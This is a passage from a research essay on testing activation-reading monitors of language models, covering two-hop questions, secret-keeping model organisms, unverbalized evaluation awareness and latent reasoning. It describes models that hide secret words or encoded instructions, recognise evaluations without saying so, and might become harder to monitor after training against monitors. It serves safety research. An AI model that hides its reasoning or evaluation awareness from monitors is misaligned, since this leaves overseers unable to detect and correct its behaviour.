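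The main tests used models that researchers had trained to keep secrets. In a word-guessing game called Taboo, versions of Gemma-2-9B gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. In another test, Llama-3.3-70B received an encoded instruction and followed it without stating it. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier activation-based method. The decoded instruction resembles a hidden intermediate, but the oracle may instead have recovered the encoded text and decoded it itself.

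*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that probes could identify the secret word almost perfectly even when the prompt was about something unrelated, because fine-tuning had left a permanent trace of it. An oracle that names the word may be detecting this trace, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model was using the word at that moment. The intermediate in a two-hop question changes from one question to the next, so an oracle can't rely on a permanent trace to name it.

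### Oracles that stop reporting a concept

Bersia and Gaintseva wanted to know whether an oracle gets better at finding a secret if it trains on the model that keeps it. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained an oracle on each copy. For models that gave hints and had trained only on the game, the results were:

| What the oracle trained on | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
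|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

The oracles that should have had the most information about the secret word were the worst at reporting it. Probes could still detect the word inside these oracles, but the information was lost in their middle-to-late layers, as they turned the input into an answer. This is possibly because the word was present throughout training regardless of the correct answer, so the oracles learned to ignore it. The differences between oracles were smaller for models that refused to discuss the secret, and all the oracles did worse on those models. The study also covers only five words and one small model.

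For tests that use invented facts, this is another reason to train the oracle on a copy of the model that never learned them. It also shows that a single hit rate is weak evidence of how well oracles work in general. On secret words, rates ranged from 21% to 94%, depending on the model, the prompts and the oracle's training data.

### Verbalizers that invent details

An oracle can also produce a fluent answer with no basis in the activation. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, give the example of a sentence about an awards ceremony that Carl Reiner hosted on 9 March 2002. A verbalizer might report only that a ceremony took place, or give the wrong date or host. They suggest several possible causes, including too little training data and the verbalizer's learned tendency to produce typical text.

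One study tested verbalizers on 1,560 short texts, giving each one only the activation at the last token and asking about the text's gist and one detail. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, an activation oracle answered 99.9% of the questions but scored only 0.38 out of 1 for gist and 0.47 for detail. If asked for Tesla's age, a monitor like that would give one whether or not the activation contained it.

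Zhao and colleagues propose first reconstructing the source text from the activation, then giving the reconstruction to a separate model that answers the questions. Their best version for Llama scored about 0.62 on both measures. The method also makes errors easier to trace, because a person can check the reconstruction. But it trains a model to reconstruct text, so a high score on these texts doesn't show that a verbalizer can find unstated intermediates.

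Natural language autoencoders try to discourage made-up details in another way. One model describes an activation in words, a second reconstructs the activation from that description, and both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. The description can still contain wrong details if the second model learns to ignore them or to interpret them as something other than their ordinary meaning.

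Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested such systems on vectors whose content they had chosen. They combined activations for three words, as in king − man + woman, and looked for the fourth, "queen", in the description. Across four models, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the target. Because "woman" alone might have suggested "queen", they also looked only at cases where the third word by itself never produced the target, and the rate was still 77% to 82%. A two-hop test could use the same control by checking whether the monitor reports 86 when given only the activation for Tesla's name.

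### Scoring a monitor on 200 questions

Suppose a model answers 200 two-hop questions immediately, 120 correctly and 80 incorrectly. Its answers to one-hop questions confirm that it knows both facts needed for each two-hop question. For each two-hop question, the monitor names one intermediate or reports nothing. The numbers are illustrative.

| What the researchers count | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
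| Right intermediate, model answered correctly | 84 of 120 | 70% |
| Right intermediate, model answered incorrectly | 32 of 80 | 40% |
| Same label, activations from another question | 12 of 200 | 6% |
| Same label, question that doesn't need the intermediate | 30 of 200 | 15% |

The third row is a shuffled-activation baseline. For example, the researchers give the monitor activations from the Kant question and count how often it still reports Tesla's age. A monitor that guesses common ages would score well on this baseline, but one that recovers the words of the question and works out the age itself would not, because the shuffle changes the words too.

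The fourth row measures false reports, using questions such as "In which country was Tesla born?" that don't require his age. If the monitor outputs "86", it has probably supplied a familiar fact about Tesla, though the model may also have recalled his age without needing it. Neither control detects a monitor that works out the age itself only when the question requires it. To detect that, researchers need questions about facts the model gets wrong. If the model gives Tesla's age at death as 87 and the monitor outputs "86", the number probably came from the monitor.

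A monitor is more likely to produce a false report when it gets several attempts. If each attempt has an independent 15% chance of a false report, four attempts have a 48% chance of producing at least one. Blasi Núñez and colleagues therefore give separate figures for a single description and for any of several. Counting a hit at any layer also makes a false report more likely.

The 70% hit rate also has more than one explanation. Let *q* be the share of questions on which the model computed the intermediate, *s* the share of those intermediates that the monitor reports, and *f* the rate of false reports when there is nothing to find. Then

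hit rate = *q* × *s* + (1 − *q*) × *f*.

With *f* at 15%, the hit rate is 70% if the model always computes the intermediate and the monitor catches it 70% of the time. The hit rate is also 70% if the model takes a shortcut on a fifth of the questions and the monitor catches 84% of the intermediates the model does compute. In the first case every miss is a monitor error, while in the second more than half come from questions where the model skipped the step. Patching can help to tell these cases apart because it gives separate evidence about *q*.

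The same formula gives a rough estimate for the wrong answers. If the monitor catches 70% to 84% of intermediates there too, a 40% hit rate means the model computed the intermediate on 36% to 45% of those questions, or about 29 to 36 of the 80. If the model represents intermediates more weakly when it fails, the monitor will catch fewer of them and the true number will be higher.

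## What single-pass tests leave untested

A monitor could do well on those 200 questions and still fail on a model that reasons at length about a real task. In a two-hop question, the intermediate is one word or number, it is used only briefly, and the task creates no incentive to hide it. These conditions may not hold in long reasoning, where researchers have tested monitors much less.

### Following a value through a long text

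In a long chain of thought, a model may write a value, revise it and read it back hundreds of tokens later. For example, it might write that Tesla died at 87 and correct this to 86 two lines later. Both numbers then stay in the KV cache. A monitor that still reports "87" has found something real in the activations, but the value is out of date. A question answered without a chain of thought can't test whether a monitor makes this mistake, because the model writes no intermediate values to revise.

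Bauer and colleagues released AObench, a set of tests for activation oracles. Several of the tests use reasoning traces. One, "Not Just Reading Tokens", gives the oracle the same tokens from different earlier contexts and checks whether its answer changes meaningfully. An oracle that only recovered those tokens would give the same answer each time. The new training recipe improved performance on this test considerably. However, an oracle could also pass by recovering the earlier text from the activations, which the oracle in Jakkli and colleagues' edited examples seems to have done.

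The new recipe raised the average score across the benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance. The largest gain came from training on questions about the model's own reasoning. Reading later layers also helped. Performance with one layer peaked at 62% of the model's depth, and reading five neighbouring layers worked better than reading one. Bauer and colleagues nevertheless call the gains in capability marginal and say the oracle mainly became easier to use.

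A footnote in their paper reports a result that matters more for monitoring. Early in the project, they trained a model on the same task, giving it all the preceding text but no activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They are too unsure of this result to offer it as strong evidence. They write that if it held on every task, oracles could still show what a particular activation contains but would be no more useful for monitoring than a model that reads only the text.

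Other evidence from reasoning traces is also weak or easily explained by the text. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) compares probes with surface statistics, such as repetition, as predictors of whether a chain of thought will end. It scores both by AUC, the probability that a monitor gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The probes scored between 0.56 and 0.62 at nine points along the reasoning. They beat the surface statistics at eight of them, but the advantage wasn't statistically significant at any single point.

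*Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) comes closer to tracking an intermediate. It applies probes for concepts such as a person or a US state to a model that reasons in encoded text. The probes' signal peaked where the text discussed the concept, most clearly in the middle layers. This shows that a probe can follow a topic as it comes and goes. But the encoded text also expressed the concept, so anyone who decoded it could have followed the topic without a probe.

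A model's written reasoning is sometimes a better source than its activations. When Ferreira and colleagues limited their monitors to the reasoning, without the answer, a text reader mostly beat a probe on written maths solutions. When models had relied on a suggested answer, their answer contradicted the last step of their working in 79% of cases, compared with 4% of other cases. On commonsense questions, the rates were 26% and 7%, and probes had some advantage. A monitor that reads activations adds the most when the written argument fits the answer but didn't produce it.

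### Concepts without a single right word

Everyone can agree on whether "86" is a correct report, but there is no agreed label for a goal, an intention, or evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by having another language model search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested.

Models can mention being evaluated less often even as they become better at recognizing evaluations. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite tests of two Claude models by the UK's AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it spontaneously mentioned being evaluated only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

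Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to label each conversation. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training suppressed remarks about evaluation, and about the sign, in the model's reasoning. They used the sign in the answer as the ground-truth label.

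On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model added the sign 5% of the time by default. This rose to 94.3% when the model was told in the system prompt that it was under evaluation, and fell to zero when it was told that it wasn't. Without such a statement, the sign mostly tracks whether a prompt looks like an exam question. It appeared on 99.7% of MMLU's multiple-choice questions, and it correlated slightly negatively with the original model's remarks that someone might be testing its intentions. A monitor could therefore score well on this label by learning to recognise exam formats, without detecting whether a model suspects that its intentions are being tested.

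The researchers then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations. They built all their monitors from the original model, so none had learned what the sign means. The table gives the AUC of the best probe, lens readout and oracle readout at the position just before the reasoning starts, which was the best position to read from.

| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
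| WildChat (conversations with real users) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (evaluation awareness) | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (evaluation awareness) | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

These figures overstate performance because each comes from the best of ten probes, 22 lens readouts or 18 oracle readouts. The BBH scores may also reflect prompt format, since a prompt's opening word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973. Oracle training added little, since the same language model without it reached a median of 0.580 with its own best readout. The probes fell to near chance on WildChat and Triggers later in the reasoning.

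Donnelly and colleagues conclude that current methods can't yet reliably detect this kind of awareness, even in what they consider an easy case. Their conclusion is fair, but some apparent misses may not be monitor errors. The model may recognise a test only while composing its answer, in which case the sign would appear even though the monitor had nothing to detect earlier. Fine-tuning may also have changed the activations enough to weaken monitors built on the original model.

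Steering the model by adding one of the probe directions to its activations raised the rate of the sign on HarmBench from 5% to 40.8%. Yet the same direction predicted the sign no better than chance, with a median AUC of 0.485. Adding a direction can evidently change a model's behaviour even if the direction doesn't predict when the model will behave that way without steering.

### Models that have learned to hide something

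A two-hop test measures a monitor under favourable conditions, because the model has no incentive to hide Tesla's age. Even Donnelly and colleagues' model had learned only to leave information out of its written reasoning, and its training never penalised activations that a monitor could read.

Training that changed what a model represents, on purpose or as a side effect, could make a monitor less accurate while the behaviour it should catch continued. Ferreira and colleagues cite earlier evidence that training against a monitor can make written reasoning less informative, and that probes on activations are vulnerable too. They leave open whether their results would still hold after reinforcement learning. Researchers can't use a good score on cooperative puzzles to estimate how well a monitor would work after such training, so they would need to repeat the tests whenever training might have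 changed the model's representations.

### Immediate answers from models trained to reason

Many current models learn to write out their reasoning before they answer, so an immediate answer is unusual for them. In a single-pass test, a model might do work that it would normally postpone, or leave work undone because it has learned to write first. In either case, a monitor's score on the test might not carry over to normal use.

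The problem is limited, because later tokens don't affect the activations at earlier ones. If researchers put the empty reasoning section after the question and change nothing before it, the vectors at "Tesla" and "died" are the same as if the model had reasoned at length. A monitor that finds 86 at "died" would also find it there in normal use. Only later positions can differ, including the one where the model answers. Putting an instruction or worked examples before the question removes this guarantee, since the question's tokens can attend to them.

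Researchers can also let the model start reasoning normally before they force an answer. In one AObench task, the oracle reads activations from this reasoning and must predict which option the model would choose if interrupted and forced to answer. The activations are normal, but the label is still a forced answer, which may differ from the one the model would have reached uninterrupted.

### False alarms over thousands of tokens

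A long task can produce tens of thousands of tokens, most of them unrelated to the concept a monitor is looking for. A monitor that raises a false alarm on one token in a thousand will raise ten, on average, in a harmless trace of 10,000 tokens. For 99% of such traces to pass without an alarm, the rate per token, *f*, must satisfy

1 − (1 − *f*)^10,000 ≤ 0.01,

which puts *f* at about one in a million if errors are independent.

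Two hundred puzzles can't establish a rate that low. If a monitor made no false reports on 200 control questions, its true rate of false reports could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million tokens without a false report, or 300 traces of 10,000 tokens. Errors on neighbouring tokens probably occur together, so the number of tokens needed could be higher.

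Dangerous behaviour is also rare, which makes each alarm less informative. Suppose 100 of 100,000 traces are harmful, and a monitor catches 90 of them while flagging 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 1,089 alarms, of which only 8% are correct.

A monitor in use also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Bauer and colleagues found that an oracle asked to detect sycophancy was right only 50% of the time, because it tended to answer "No" to everything. The scores behind its answers still contained information about sycophancy, with an AUC of 0.83, so Bauer and colleagues recommend comparing oracles by AUC. But someone who deploys an oracle has to choose the threshold in advance, and a good AUC doesn't show that the threshold will suit new text.

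Asking an oracle repeatedly can reduce false claims. On the secret-word game, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6% of the time when it answered once. When they kept only cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. By these figures, the rule discards about six in ten of the correct answers, and it needs ten answers per reading. Probes need much less compute to run on every token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that probes are appealing as safety monitors partly because they reuse activations the model has already computed, so no second language model has to process the whole text.

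### Reasoning in continuous vectors

Some experimental models, such as those trained with Coconut or CODI, fall outside both kinds of test because they have no readable reasoning and take more than one pass. At each reasoning step, the model uses its final-layer vector as the input at the next position, without choosing a token. CODI first sends the vector through a small extra network. After a fixed number of these "continuous thoughts", usually six, the model goes back to writing and gives its answer. For a model with *L* layers, six thoughts lengthen the longest path from about *L* layers to about 7*L*.

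Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, applied the logit lens to such thoughts in small GPT-2 and Llama models. One maths problem asked how long someone spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The model's thoughts showed 30, then 40, then 70. The researchers found a complete valid solution in 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model. Solutions taken from other problems turned up in only 2% to 8%.

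These rates count numbers from the question as inputs to a step. When those numbers weren't counted, the rates for three of the four models fell to between 8% and 17%, because the models' thoughts held results but few of the numbers that went into them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also wrote a procedure that doesn't need the right solution. It generates a calculation that could have produced the top number in a thought, changes one number in the question and checks whether the thought changes accordingly. For the best model, the procedure verified a full solution for 93% of correct answers when one of three such checks had to succeed, and 67% when all three had to. The researchers don't claim that the models use the steps found this way.

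Their other experiments support that caution. On two sets of logic problems, the models almost always gave the same answer without continuous thoughts. The researchers also trained four models that could each answer immediately, after written reasoning or after continuous thoughts. On maths, continuous thoughts added little to what these models could do in one pass. They changed accuracy by less than six percentage points compared with answering immediately, and slightly lowered it in two of the four models. Written reasoning beat continuous thoughts in all four, by 3.5 to 29.3 points.

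*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) reports lower recovery rates. Every intermediate result appeared in order for 39% of questions with CODI and 19% with Coconut, compared with 3.8% for a control without reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe included only correct answers and accepted several alternative solutions, which may explain much of why their figures are higher.

The same paper describes a test that replaces a model's thought with one from a slightly altered version of the question. CODI's answer followed the altered question in 40% of pairs, but the decoded thought showed the altered values in only 25%. For Coconut, the decoded thought showed the altered values in 45% of pairs, but the answer followed them in only 9%. So the readout missed much of what drove CODI's answers, and much of what it found in Coconut had no effect on the answer. In models trained with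 the paper's own method, the decoded thought showed the change in more than 90% of the cases where the answer followed the altered question. How readable a model's thoughts are therefore depends partly on how developers train it.

Some developers train models to have continuous thoughts that can be decoded into text. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) describes a model trained so that its written steps can be reconstructed from its continuous thoughts, without the original question or image. Such training doesn't always work. Ferreira and colleagues tested SIM-CoT, a version of CODI with a similar decoder, and found that on commonsense questions the decoder returned the same uninformative phrase, beginning "People", for every thought. A probe on the answer's activations could still detect whether the model had relied on a suggestion.

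Missing steps don't always mean that the readout has failed. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained small CODI models on chains of arithmetic with known intermediates:

*s*₁ = *x*₁, *s*ₜ = *s*ₜ₋₁ × *x*ₜ + 1 (mod 50).

Every intermediate appeared in the thoughts when the chain had two or three hops. With four or more, only the last one or two appeared, even when the model had 20 thoughts on the longest chains. When the researchers replaced 50 with a prime such as 41, accuracy dropped sharply, and no intermediate appeared on long chains.

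They attribute the difference to how much information each step erases. Multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 leaves only five possible results, whatever the earlier value was. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 share a factor with 50 and so lose some information. A model can therefore often reach the answer from the last few steps and a rough summary of the rest. When the divisor is prime, no step loses information, so the answer depends on every earlier step. If a monitor reports no early intermediate values when the divisor is 50, it may be right, because the model doesn't need their exact values.

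It also matters when a monitor reads a concept. In the two-hop version, the intermediate was readable in all six thoughts. The researchers corrupted an early input and then restored the right activations at different points. This repair worked every time at the marker that opens the reasoning, about 80% of the time at the first thought, about 70% at the second, and never at the later ones. A monitor reading the sixth thought would detect the right number at a point where restoring it no longer changes the answer.

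Continuous thoughts may not pass information along in order, either. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, altered one step at a time and measured the effect on later ones. Each step of written reasoning mostly influenced the next, but in Coconut and CODI the influence often skipped steps. In Coconut, it often went straight from an early thought to the last. A monitor designed to detect Pushkin's age, then Nebraska, then the goldenrod could be checking for a sequence that the model doesn't follow.

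In experiments by Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), reported in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, most answers didn't depend on the model's continuous thoughts. Removing every thought changed only 10.7% of answers. Replacing them all with another question's thoughts changed 2.5%, compared with 95% when the researchers did the same with written reasoning. The thoughts may still resemble written steps, since a simple linear map could recover the representations of those steps from them. Small edits to an early thought also changed more than 20% of answers, and the researchers call the thoughts faithful encodings of the reasoning.

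These are small models, and most learned to reason by imitating written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that a model might be much harder to interpret if it learned continuous reasoning during pretraining.

### The case for starting with written reasoning

Korbak and colleagues argue that once a task is hard enough, a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory. They expect many of the most harmful actions to be that hard, though not all. If they are right, long written reasoning is the obvious place to test a monitor, and being good at finding "86" may seldom matter.

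Starting with puzzles could also lead researchers to reject good monitors. A number that the model needs for only a few layers is hard to detect. A plan that shapes thousands of tokens might leave a stronger signal, and a monitor could detect it even if it missed Tesla's age. Results from Bauer and colleagues give this idea some support. Their oracle invented fewer details when given activations from more positions, and a long trace has many positions.

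Single-pass tests are still relevant to written reasoning because a standard transformer produces that reasoning through many forward passes. A monitor that reads activations is worth adding to detect what the model computes in those passes but doesn't write down, and researchers can best establish what that is with short puzzles. Models also differ in how much they need to write, and GPT-6 Astra already does far more in one pass than its predecessors.

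This reply covers only content that a model computes and uses within one pass. A model could also keep an unwritten goal in its KV cache and carry it from token to token while its text discusses something else. Two-hop questions don't involve such a goal. The reply does show that failures on puzzles are easier to diagnose, since a wrong report on a long trace could come from the monitor, the label or a misleading text. But it doesn't show that a monitor must pass the puzzles before anyone tries it on longer reasoning. Researchers could run both kinds of test from the beginning and use the puzzle results to interpret the results on longer reasoning.

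### Putting the text back in stages

A staged test could connect single-pass tasks to tasks where the model writes text before answering. It would keep the question and the monitor fixed and gradually restore the text between question and answer. At each stage, a second monitor, equally trained but given only the question and the text, would try to name the same intermediate concept. The percentages below are invented to show how to read the results.

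| Text between question and answer | Monitor | Text-only monitor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 5% | 65 points |
| Filler dots | 66% | 5% | 61 points |
| Reasoning with the intermediate removed | 52% | 8% | 44 points |
| Full reasoning | 97% | 97% | 0 points |

The monitor scores highest in the last row, where it adds nothing. The informative drop, between the second and third rows, would suggest that ordinary text makes the intermediate harder to find, or that the model handles it differently when there is text to read. Patching at each stage could help separate these explanations.

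*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) offers precedents for both middle stages, though it is about accuracy, not monitoring. In its main experiment, the researchers took a model's own reasoning, removed numbers from it and had the model complete the answer. In another, they padded a short solution with fluent but irrelevant text until it was as long as a wordy one. Lengths should match here too. If the reasoning takes 60 tokens, the filler stage should have 60 dots, or the number of positions will change along with the content.

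For the third stage, researchers have to remove the number before the model reads the text. If they let the model write "Tesla died at 86" and hide the number only from the text-only monitor, the later activations will still contain it. They also have to remove anything that gives the number away, such as Tesla's dates of birth and death. A high score from the text-only monitor at this stage would mean that something has leaked. For this check to work, the facts should be invented, and only the model under study should have learned them.

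The last stage can still be useful if the researchers alter the written number, for example to "Tesla died at 79", and see whether the model answers gold or radon. Gold would mean that the model used the written number, and radon that it probably relied on its own memory. Someone who reads only the text can't tell in advance which answer the model will give, so a monitor that predicts it from earlier activations adds information even when the full reasoning is visible. Another version could state one age and correct it a few lines later, to test whether the monitor's report changes when the value the model is using changes.
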